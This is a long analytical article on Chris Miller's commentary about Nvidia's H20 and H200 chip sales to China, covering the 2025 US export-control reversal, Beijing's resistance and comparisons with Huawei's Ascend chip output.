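# Chris Miller on Nvidia's H20 Sales to China in 2025

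## The H20 chip, the ban and the reversal

In April 2025 the United States government barred Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to customers in China. It reversed the ban in July, and in August President Donald Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales in return. Reporters and podcast hosts asked the historian Chris Miller about the reversal. On *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, Miller said that both sides of the debate agreed that the stakes were whether American or Chinese firms would lead in AI, but disagreed about the means. One side wanted to hold Chinese AI firms back by restricting their access to computing power, while the other wanted to sell to them in the hope that they would come to rely on American technology.

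Miller is a professor at the Fletcher School, Tufts University's school of international affairs, and a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. His biography at the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, lists his subjects as semiconductors, supply chains and the geopolitics of technology. His book *Chip War* won the Financial Times prize for business book of the year in 2022, the year Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The book made him an obvious person to call whenever the rules changed. He is a historian, not a chip engineer, and on ChinaTalk he left the technical figures to his fellow guest Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND. Most of the numbers people remember from that conversation are Heim's.

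### What Nvidia built

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training sets those weights from data, and inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Training depends mainly on computing throughput, the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs per second. Inference depends more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip reads and writes its memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip must fetch the weights from memory again. If the weights fill 80 gigabytes, a chip with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second can read them 50 times a second, so it can give a single user at most about 50 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic.

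To raise bandwidth, chip designers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM at scale. Developers program Nvidia's chips through the company's own software, CUDA, and a firm that has built its systems on CUDA would have to rewrite a good deal of code to switch to another maker's chips.

Nvidia designed the H20 around US export limits. It had already sold China the H800, a slightly modified version of the H100, until the US government blocked that too. The October 2023 limits capped a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, roughly its computation for a given area of silicon, but not its memory bandwidth. Nvidia therefore cut the H20's computation and, as Heim put it on ChinaTalk, "maxed out" its memory bandwidth. By his figures, the H20 has about one seventh of the H100's computing throughput and about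 one fourteenth of the newer B100's. But it carries six stacks of HBM where the H100 has five, and it moves about 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100 can.

How much this matters depends on the task. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wanted the sales stopped, put the H20 at 20% faster than the H100 on inference tasks. The H20 has six stacks of memory to the H100's five, so a gain of about that size is expected where memory is the bottleneck. The advantage should shrink when a chip serves many users at once, because each weight it fetches is then used in several calculations and the H20's weaker computing power starts to limit its speed. Still, Washington had barred the H100 from China while allowing a chip that was faster on inference tasks by this estimate.

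This gap looked tolerable when the 2023 limits took effect, because regulators worried mainly about the training of large models. Later models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they may need much more inference to produce the many extra tokens for the same question. Developers also began to use inference during training. They have a model generate text to train its successor, or make many attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning, which rewards the successful ones. Heim argued that these changes had made the H20 more useful than it was when Nvidia designed it.

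The H20 is a poor training chip, but it can still be used for training. The Institute for Progress pointed to Tencent's own reports, which suggest that the company may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. Heim called the H20 "not an amazing chip" for training but added that a firm already working in CUDA avoids the pain of switching. Miller said on the podcast that somebody who wants to stop China from training high-end models will look at computing throughput, while somebody who wants to constrain inference will look at memory bandwidth. He did not say which of these goals the United States should pursue. Trump had called the H20 "obsolete" that same week, which was defensible for throughput but not for bandwidth, at least compared with the H100. That comparison does not cover what Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could offer instead.

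### From April to August

In early April the chip industry expected a ban. *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025), an NPR report, cites two unnamed sources who said that officials had prepared controls on the H20 for months and could have imposed them that week. The White House put the plan on hold after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club that cost a million dollars a head. One of the sources said that Nvidia had promised new investment in American data centres. The reporters could not establish whether Huang raised the chip with Trump at the dinner. Chinese firms had been stockpiling the H20, buying $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year, which the Institute for Progress converted into about 1.3 million chips.

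Miller called the reprieve "a major victory for the country", meaning China, in comments to NPR reported by Feng and Allyn. He said Nvidia had reduced the chip's performance to make it legal to sell, but it was still "better than many, perhaps most, of China's homegrown chips". He added that China could not make as many chips as it needed and was "critically reliant" on imports from Nvidia. Miller did not tell NPR what the policy should be, but his comments show that he rated the H20 highly four months before the argument over the revenue share.

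The reprieve ended on 9 April, the day NPR published its story. Nvidia (2025) later disclosed in a regulatory filing that the government had informed it that day that it would need an export licence, granted case by case, to ship the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data with one another), or a combination of the two. The 2023 limits had not restricted these properties. The government said the new requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

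The Institute for Progress had made a similar case shortly before Nvidia's disclosure. Existing rules banned the export of such chips for use in a supercomputer above a certain size, and the institute calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach it. To stay within the law, the buyers of 1.3 million chips would have had to spread them over roughly 500 separate data centres. The institute thought this very unlikely, because AI developers gain a great deal from putting chips together in one place. This is a strong argument that some buyers probably broke the rule, but it does not prove that any particular buyer did.

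On 14 April officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a news report carried by Fidelity. Nvidia disclosed this the next day and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The charges would cover H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves, according to DatacenterDynamics. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market and could not easily sell the stock elsewhere.

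The government had imposed the ban through an "is informed" letter, which binds the company that receives it and takes effect without the usual rule-making. This made the ban quick to impose and easy to relax. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note of July 2025, points out that no final rule had followed the letter. It also notes that the letter came on 9 April, the day the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. Shortly before, China had put export controls on seven rare earths, metals that many industries need for magnets and electronics.

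Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced on its blog that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it that it would grant the licences. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang repeated the news on CGTN, a Chinese state television network.

The administration's explanations are hard to reconcile. In April it cited the supercomputer risk. According to Rhodium Group, officials first claimed in July that they had always meant the ban as a bargaining chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that month that the United States had given way on the H20 in return for rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would be no such trade. Lutnick also argued that selling the chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but that reason would have applied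 equally in April, when the government banned the sales.

The revenue share came last, on 11 August, when Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its H20 sales in China. He said he had first asked for 20%. Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, reported for Fortune that AMD, Nvidia's American rival, accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip. Critics at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that less than three weeks earlier the administration had published an AI strategy that called for stronger export controls.

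The government did not lift the April restriction in August. Nvidia, which had needed no licence for the H20 between October 2023 and April 2025, still needed one afterwards. Heim stressed on ChinaTalk that officials had only begun to grant the applications, reportedly on the Friday before Trump spoke. FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the sales, had made the same point in July in *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025), writing that the requirement survived "on paper" while officials promised to approve everything. The requirement still matters because the government can stop the trade again by refusing the next application, and Chinese buyers know it. It also gives Nvidia a reason to design an even weaker chip that needs no licence. Heim, relying on press reports, put the new bandwidth ceiling for such a chip at 1.4 terabytes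 per second, about a third of the H20's.

### What Miller said, and when

Miller spoke or wrote about Chinese access to chips at least eight times in 2025. Until August, the chip under discussion was the H20. In December it was the H200, a much stronger chip that Trump decided on 8 December to let Nvidia sell to China. The date of each comment matters because an objection to selling the H200 does not necessarily apply to the H20.

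- 9 April, comments to NPR on the H20, made while the reprieve still seemed to hold.
- 3 July, an interview on the technology talk show TBPN, eleven days before Nvidia announced the reversal. The summary in TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025) covers Huawei, smuggling and the lag of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. It has no mention of the H20, and nobody should cite the interview as a verdict on the sales.
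- 11 August, a newspaper column on the H20. A podcast page, CNAS's *Selling H20 Chips to China Will Come at a Cost* (2025), lists it as "China has its own concerns about Nvidia H20 chips" and gives the outlet as the Financial Times. The opening appears in Miller's newsletter under another title, *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*. There he wrote that the reversal had looked like a straightforward win for China, and yet Beijing hesitated.
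- 13 August, the ChinaTalk episode on the H20, which takes its date from the listing by its host, Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*. Miller mostly put questions to Heim, and also asked what a weakened version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, might look like.
- 14 August, a comment to Fortune on the H20. Miller told Gordon that Congress, the media and the bureaucracy would push back, and that this would "likely also discourage a further weakening of controls". The H200 decision, less than four months later, went against that forecast.
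- 2 December, written testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Here, Miller (2025), in *China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, warned that large-scale sales of advanced chips to China would undermine America's "commanding lead in computing power". He named neither the H20 nor the H200, and Trump had not yet announced his decision on the latter. At the hearing, MeriTalk reported, he also told senators that the country needed to tighten its export controls.
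- 9 December, a television interview on the H200, PBS News Hour's *U.S. plan to sell advanced AI chips to China raises concerns* (2025). Miller said that selling these chips would "almost certainly enhance China's A.I. capabilities".
- 10 December, a Washington Post column on the H200, *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China*, mainly about the American technology firms that had come to support controls.

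## Whether selling chips would keep China dependent

Commerce Secretary Lutnick, quoted by Rhodium Group, said the aim of selling was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", meaning Nvidia's chips and the software that runs on them. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wanted to allow as many sales as possible so that American firms would keep a share of the Chinese market and Huawei would advance more slowly. Miller described Sacks's view in his December column, along with Huang's view that exports raise Nvidia's market share and so sustain American leadership in technology.

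The argument depends heavily on how hard it is for developers to leave CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huang told an audience in Beijing in July 2025 that more than 1.5 million developers in China were building on Nvidia's platform, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. As long as they stay there, few people test and repair CANN, the software framework for Huawei's chips. CANN then remains worse than CUDA, which gives other developers a reason to stay with Nvidia too. Huawei also loses sales that would have helped pay for its next chip, and Washington keeps a supply it can threaten to cut off. Heim opposed the sales, but he accepted on ChinaTalk that Huawei's software suffers when fewer people use it.

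*How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends a similar policy of selling China highly capable chips, but not the best. It does not mention CUDA, and argues instead that a shortage of American chips gives Huawei a larger market, so Huawei will invest more. It adds that Huawei has a large presence in phones, laptops, connected cars and factory equipment in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, which gives buyers there a reason to choose its data-centre chips too, if those chips are nearly as good as American ones.

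Both versions assume that American sales would weaken China's drive to replace American chips. Rhodium Group argued that the policy itself gives reason to doubt this. If Washington means to allow better chips as Huawei's improve, it must relax the rules further each time Huawei advances. A Chinese firm that prefers Nvidia would then still gain by supporting Huawei, because Huawei's progress would give it access to better Nvidia chips.

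On ChinaTalk, Miller reduced the dispute to three questions of fact: how dependent the Chinese were willing to become, how dependent the United States could make them, and whether it could use that dependence later. He did not answer them in August 2025, but he offered a comparison that helps answer them.

### Chips and lithography tools

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Miller said that people who expect chip sales to create leverage are thinking of these machines. A country that relies on them, he said, has no suppliers of its own and needs perhaps a decade to replicate them. He asked Heim whether the same is true of AI chips.

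Heim had given much of his answer before Miller asked the question. He had said that moving from CUDA to Huawei's software is painful, but that "we can model this as a one-time transition cost", and that Google had made such a move when it adopted its own processors, called TPUs. He answered the lithography question with the example of Volkswagen, which made a great deal of money in China without stopping the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD.

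The comparison with Google is fair as far as software goes. A company can hire engineers to rewrite code, whereas a chipmaker without ASML's machines has to reproduce both the machines and the suppliers behind them. Whether a firm should pay to switch depends on how likely it thinks a cut-off is and how much it would lose. The April ban had shown that a cut-off could happen. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) argued in July that the abrupt U-turn had given Beijing more evidence of its vulnerability and would strengthen its desire for self-reliance. Just Security called the switching costs "significant, but surmountable" and noted that Chinese developers were already planning for them. Huawei was reportedly working on translation software that would let CUDA-based models run on its Ascend chips. Rhodium Group compared this to Huawei's phone operating system, which ran Android apps at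 first and dropped them once developers had written native ones.

Still, the change has been harder than "one-time" suggests. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, a DeepLearning.AI article, cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei chips delayed the model. Just Security described DeepSeek as dependent on American chips for training while it adapted its software to run finished models on Chinese ones. Nvidia's technology therefore seems much harder to replace for training than for inference, and the H20 is mainly an inference chip.

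Chinese firms also depend on Nvidia for a reason unrelated to software. They would want Nvidia's chips even if CANN were excellent, because Huawei cannot make enough of its own. American sales did not create that need, and it will last until Chinese factories catch up. The shortage also weakens the claim that sales deprive Huawei of revenue, since a company that can sell everything it makes loses little to a competitor. Heim said that if he ran the Chinese government, he would make sure Huawei sold every chip it could produce and then "fill the rest with some nice Nvidia chips".

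Washington's leverage is limited because it can stop future deliveries but cannot recall chips that a customer already has. *The Wall Street Journal's China Won't Get Addicted to America's Chips (2025)*, a letter to the editor, cites Rush Doshi and Chris McGuire's argument that sales would use up American leverage by allowing China to stockpile chips that are now scarce. This objection is strongest if the buyer can stockpile several years' supply, and weaker if it needs each new generation of chips as it appears.

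### Taiwan

The technology analyst Ben Thompson had been arguing that China would be less likely to attack Taiwan if it relied on chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's designs. Schneider raised this argument on ChinaTalk and said it had reached the administration and Congress.

Miller answered that the advanced chips China buys from Taiwan are mainly processors for smartphones and PCs, not AI chips. China would put that supply at risk by attacking Taiwan whether or not Washington licensed the H20, so the licence can add only a little to any deterrent. Miller also doubted that Xi Jinping cared as much about AI as the argument requires. SMIC was still using much of its scarce, advanced seven-nanometre capacity for smartphone chips, which Miller thought China would not do if it believed it was in a race for artificial general intelligence. This second point is weaker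 than the first, because SMIC may simply have been filling existing orders for them.

Heim accepted the deterrence argument "on the margin". Schneider guessed that chips would rank about twelfth among the things a Chinese leader would weigh before a war. He added that a large American lead in AI might also deter an attack, if it convinced Beijing that China would lose.

### Why Beijing objected to the H20

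The Chinese government reacted mildly at first. On 15 July 2025 a foreign ministry spokesman repeated the usual objections to politicising trade, while Chinese firms hurried to place orders. Geopolitechs reported that most people in the industry still considered the H20 the best choice for inference in performance and cost. But within weeks, state bodies had turned against the chip.

Miller proposed three explanations on ChinaTalk. China's security services might be paranoid, especially since Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. People in the government or around Huawei might want to discourage private firms from buying the H20 so that Huawei would not lose customers to it. Or Beijing might be pressing Nvidia to lobby Washington for further concessions. Miller said that all three seemed relevant but that he did not know how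 much weight to give each. Schneider warned against looking for one master plan, since several ministries with different priorities were trying to influence policy.

These explanations predict different behavior. If officials feared hidden controls, they should have been wary of every Nvidia chip. If they wanted to protect Huawei, they should have been strictest on chips that competed with Huawei's. If they were bargaining, their objections should have faded once Washington offered more.

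The first formal step came on 31 July, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulator cited unnamed American experts who, it said, had described Nvidia's ability to track and disable chips remotely. The regulator also mentioned that American lawmakers had called for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The reference to Congress fits Miller's first explanation well, and the fear had some basis, because American politicians were proposing a bill to track chips. But Heim thought Beijing had misread the bill. Its supporters wanted to catch chips on their way into China through countries such as Malaysia, and they would learn little from the location of a chip already in China.

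The complaints soon went beyond security. The Daily Star's *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning* recounts that on 10 August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster called the H20 unsafe, technologically backward and bad for the environment. Two days later Semafor's *Beijing warns against buying Nvidia's H20 chips* (2025) reported that the government was urging companies to avoid the chip, partly because of its quality. The environmental charge had a basis in an official efficiency rule, which Schneider described as setting a minimum of half a teraflop (half a trillion operations per second) per watt, while the H20 manages 0.37. But the rule measures computation, which Nvidia had deliberately cut, and Heim said the H20 was far more efficient than any Huawei chip at running finished models. A regulator worried about spying would not need arguments about quality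 or electricity, so these complaints favour the view that Beijing was protecting Huawei.

The same month, the authorities asked large buyers to justify their purchases, according to the headline of the Financial Times' *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips* (2025). There was also evidence for the bargaining explanation. Egypt Independent cited a report that Beijing had asked Washington to lift its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Heim said that if he were China, he would ask for the memory before the H20, because it would improve China's own chips.

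### The September instruction

Accounts differ on what Beijing did next. Bishop (2025), in *Nvidia and China; EU and rare earth magnets; US-China*, relays a Financial Times report that the internet regulator had told Chinese firms to stop testing and cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer Nvidia chip for the Chinese market than the H20. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, an essay from DeepLearning.AI, says more broadly that China had barred its major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips. The narrower version is safer to cite because it names the model and the regulator. Washington had negotiated a 15% share of H20 sales to China, but Nvidia had already said that it did not expect Chinese orders for the chip, so the two versions differ little in practice.

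Regulators had also called in the Chinese companies Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, which all make their own chips, and asked how those chips compared with the ones Nvidia sold in China. The answers would help officials decide whether they could do without Nvidia, but not help them find a backdoor.

*High Stakes* took the ban as a strong sign that China trusted its own chips, and mentioned a version of DeepSeek's R1 model trained on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. A run of that size does little to show whether Huawei's chips could support the largest training projects. Beijing's conduct the following year suggests that it did not think the chips were good enough for that.

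### What China let in during 2026

Trump's H200 decision of December 2025 gave China more than it had been refused in April, so it is a good test of the bargaining explanation. An academic quoted in China Daily at the time called the decision positive but said that security risks remained and purchases would depend on circumstances. Coco Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?*, in the South China Morning Post, that Beijing deliberately restricted the exports when Washington approved them in early 2026. Beijing may have been holding out for something better, such as memory chips, but bargaining alone does not explain why it kept the chips out for so long after such a large concession.

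The policy loosened in July. Feng reported that the government planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers of H200s, which analysts saw as an attempt to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers improved. Buyers would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites The Information's reporting that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips and that Beijing wanted firms to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

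That division of labour is the best evidence that Beijing was protecting Huawei. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, an inference chip that competed with Huawei's existing chips, but allowed some H200s for training, where Chinese chips fell short. Heim had said he would adopt a similar policy in Beijing's place. Security concerns explain this pattern less well, because officials who believed that Washington could switch off Nvidia's chips would have had good reason to keep them away from the country's leading AI developers. Such concerns may still help explain why the quantities stayed small.

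Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived in China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). The American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). AsiaOne reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports.

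### What the buyers wanted

Miller asked whether a procurement executive at Alibaba would follow state media, or ignore Huawei's Ascend chips because his boss had told him to build a good data centre. He recalled that parts of the American military had once used Chinese drones because they had no American ones. He also wondered whether firms might buy Ascends to please the government and leave them in a closet.

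Heim thought the big cloud companies really were hedging. They would keep buying Nvidia's chips but were also buying Huawei's Ascend chips, because they did not know when Washington would next cut them off. On this view, export controls had already given Alibaba and Tencent their own reason to help Huawei, whatever the state told them. Schneider agreed that the firms were hedging but did not expect the warnings of August 2025 to stop Alibaba from buying the H20. A month later, Nvidia expected no orders, which suggests that he underestimated the warnings.

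The firms still wanted Nvidia's products. According to one of AsiaOne's sources, by the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s was being offered in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Some chips were entering through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation chip that complies with the American rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that Nvidia told partners they might get only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so the total probably exaggerates demand. Even so, companies that had settled on Huawei would not order millions of weaker Nvidia chips.

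The answer to Miller's question seems to depend on how hard the Chinese government pushes firms to stop buying foreign chips. Firms bought the H20 in very large numbers despite an efficiency rule that already ruled it out on paper, but they could not ignore a refusal to let chips across the border.

### Whether the refusal settles the argument

China's conduct refutes the simplest version of the dependence argument, that Chinese demand will keep the country dependent on American chips as long as Washington permits sales. In July 2025, Rhodium Group had already listed Beijing's non-intervention among the assumptions behind the policy. Huang has said that American restrictions took Nvidia from a near monopoly of China's AI data-centre chips to effectively nothing. The restrictions caused much of that loss, but after August 2025 Beijing was also keeping Nvidia out.

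The claim about developers has held up better. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's hardware, and Beijing has had to allow some of it in for training. A defender of sales could fairly call this dependence and argue that it would grow if Beijing lifted its restrictions. It is less clear how Washington could use that dependence. Beijing has kept China's reliance on Nvidia small enough that it could probably manage without the chips, and it has reserved for Huawei much of the revenue that sales were supposed to take away.

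American officials may have made this outcome more likely by stating their purpose publicly. Geopolitechs reported that remarks by Lutnick, Sacks and Bessent about holding Huawei back spread on Chinese social media in July 2025 and hurt Nvidia's image there. Rhodium Group thought that keeping China dependent had merit as a strategy, and was arguably workable, before the October 2022 controls. Nobody can test that now, because by the time Washington tried the strategy, Beijing had already seen the risks of dependence during almost three years of controls.

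## How much Huawei could make in Nvidia's place

When Trump defended the revenue deal in August 2025, he said Huawei already had a "similar chip" to the H20. If he was right, a ban would end Nvidia's H20 sales to China without depriving China of much. On ChinaTalk, Miller called the claim "true to an extent" but said there were questions about both the quality of Huawei's chips and the number it could make. He asked Heim to go through the figures, so the chip specifications from that conversation come from Heim. Miller cited Commerce Secretary Lutnick's estimate of 200,000 Ascend chips a year.

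### The H20 and the Ascend 910C

By Heim's figures, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, moves 3.2 terabytes per second to and from its memory, against 4.0 for the H20, which makes the H20 25% faster on the property that matters most for inference. The H20 also uses fewer stacks of HBM, the part that China finds hardest to obtain. It has six, whereas Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight per chip.

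On paper, the 910C performs about five times as many operations per second as the H20, a lead Heim did not mention. This follows from two figures in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that argued against selling the H200: the 910C has 80% of the H200's computing throughput, and the H200 has more than six times the H20's.

The 910C's lead over the H20 is smaller in practice. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100, which has about the same throughput as the H200. That would still give the 910C roughly four times the throughput of the H20. Huawei's chips also lack built-in support for 8-bit numbers, which let a chip do about twice as many operations per second when a model can tolerate the lower precision. The H200 supports them, and the H20 is a cut-down H200, so for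 such models the 910C may have only two or three times the H20's throughput. Heim added that Huawei's chips overheat and that their software is immature.

Trump therefore understated the computing power of Huawei's chip relative to the H20 and overstated its memory. Huawei's chip was better on paper for Chinese firms that wanted raw throughput for training, although DeepSeek's trouble training R2 suggests that it could be hard to use. Firms that wanted to serve a finished model to many users had good reason to prefer the H20.

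### A million H20s against Huawei's output

Heim thought quantity mattered much more than quality. He compared a projection that Nvidia would sell China a million H20s with the 200,000 Ascends that US officials expected Huawei to make in 2025. Nvidia would supply five times as many chips and, because each H20 has higher bandwidth, about six times the total memory bandwidth. The bandwidth ratio would approach eight if Nvidia shipped the H20E, a rumoured version with newer memory that Heim thought could reach 5 terabytes per second.

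If one 910C has the computing throughput of five H20s, however, then 200,000 910Cs equal a million H20s, and Nvidia's shipments would only match Huawei's output on this measure. Heim's example therefore applies to inference much more than to training.

It also depends on the estimate of 200,000, which Patel and colleagues called "significantly off the mark". They put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascends, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The table compares the totals. It treats every chip in the officials' estimate as a 910C and leaves out the 152,000 other Ascends in Patel and colleagues' estimate.

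| | Chips | Total memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | Total throughput, in H20 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales in Heim's example | 1,000,000 | 4.0 | 1 million |
| Ascends, US officials' estimate | 200,000 | 0.64 | about 1 million |
| 910Cs only, Patel and colleagues | 653,000 | 2.1 | about 3.3 million |

On the higher estimate of Huawei's output, a million H20s would have a little under twice the total memory bandwidth of Huawei's 910Cs and less than a third of their total throughput. That would still add a great deal to China's inference capacity, but it is no longer far more than Huawei could supply. Heim said he would view sales of 200,000 chips very differently from sales of a million, and his one request was to reduce the quantity.

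Other estimates lie between these two. McGuire cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips in 2025. He also says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 for that year, but that is close to the firm's forecast for 2026. The mistake matters because McGuire treats 800,000 chips as an extreme assumption, twice the highest public estimate, when SemiAnalysis had already published that number as its own estimate. His conclusion still holds because he also calculated that, even with 800,000 chips, Huawei would have produced only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

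### Foreign parts in Huawei's chips

In his Senate testimony of December 2025, Miller said that Huawei relied on Korea for most or all of its HBM and on smuggled chips from Taiwan for most or all of its processors. He added that some of these components were bought legally before the controls took effect. The number of Ascend chips Huawei produces therefore does not measure what Chinese factories can make.

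Patel and colleagues describe how Huawei built up these stocks. It obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for about 1.45 million chips. The United States announced its memory controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. In between, Samsung sent 7 million stacks of HBM to China, out of 11.4 million it supplied in all. After the deadline, the study says, some HBM still arrived attached to non-functional chips, whose only purpose was to get it past the controls.

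The sources disagree about how many of the dies were made in China. McGuire thought SMIC might have made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies, partly because Huawei's plans showed its 2026 chips with less throughput than the 910C. A company that had mastered domestic production would not normally follow a chip with a slower one. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs. They thought memory was the limit. They expected the foreign HBM to run out around the end of 2025, after which CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could supply only about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, well below Huawei's output the year before.

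Miller's claim about memory is therefore well supported, while his claim about processors was plausible but disputed.

Miller's view of smuggling needs a similar qualification. He assumed that substantial smuggling would continue but saw no evidence of it "at a scale that impacts the strategic balance". He thought it implausible that smugglers could equip vast data centres, and mentioned that some American chip firms considered it not worth attempting because thousands of complex chips and servers are hard to connect. This argument is good for finished servers but applies less well to dies and memory, which Huawei assembles into its own products. Miller himself said that Huawei's chip business depended on such parts. The illicit trade therefore made a great difference to Huawei, even if it left the American lead over China largely intact.

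### From 5% of production to 5% of computing power

Miller's best-known figure comes from the Institute for Progress, which had collected estimates of Chinese chip production from government, consultancies and the press. The median estimates put China's capacity for "sub-7nm" chips in 2026 and 2027 at less than 5% of the West's. The term presumably includes seven-nanometre chips, since SMIC makes Huawei's processors with that technology. Miller observed that China has about 20% of world GDP, and that "having access to only 5% of the world's AI compute is a major roadblock".

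That step does not follow, because a share of production does not measure access. Chinese firms also use chips that they stockpiled, imported or rented. Earlier in the same testimony, Miller had noted that Chinese firms were training advanced models in data centres abroad because they could not get enough chips at home.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, estimates that China's remote access to foreign clouds is equivalent to a million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In his middle scenario, McGuire expected Huawei to make a million chips in 2026, each with at most 80% of an H100's throughput. On these figures, Chinese firms rent more computing power abroad than Huawei adds in a year.

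McGuire's figures also allow a rough estimate of the total. He calculated that 3 million H200s would equal about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026, so Nvidia's output that year would be worth about 33 million H200s. The rented capacity would be about 3% of that output, and Huawei would add 4% at most. Imports of permitted chips add little, because Nvidia makes them weak to comply with the rules. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, Chinese firms bought a million such chips in one year, but even if each matched an H20, together they would add only about half a percent.

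The sum is between 7% and 8%. This estimate is rough because it mixes rented capacity with factory output and leaves out older chips and smaller Chinese makers. It also compares China with Nvidia alone, and including all Western chipmakers would lower the share. Miller's 5% was probably too low as a measure of access, but his broader point holds because the corrected figure is still far below 20%.

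China seems to have the buildings and electricity for many more AI chips than it can get. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States. Including the paper's figures for other regions, China has about 22% of the total, close to its share of world GDP. These figures cover all data centres, many of which do no AI work.

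It is less clear how much of an obstacle this has been. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of the global model race and cite a series of striking open releases, such as Kimi K3. A shortage of chips has evidently not prevented Chinese firms from building strong models. But some of those firms had access to Nvidia's best chips abroad, which is now shrinking. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Days later, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described Chinese companies trying to rent capacity abroad, worried that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive could lead Washington to tighten its rules.

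Downing also reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. Smuggling continues, but the price would not be climbing like this if smugglers could meet demand. This supports Miller's judgement about finished chips.

### What SMIC's phone chips say about Beijing's priorities

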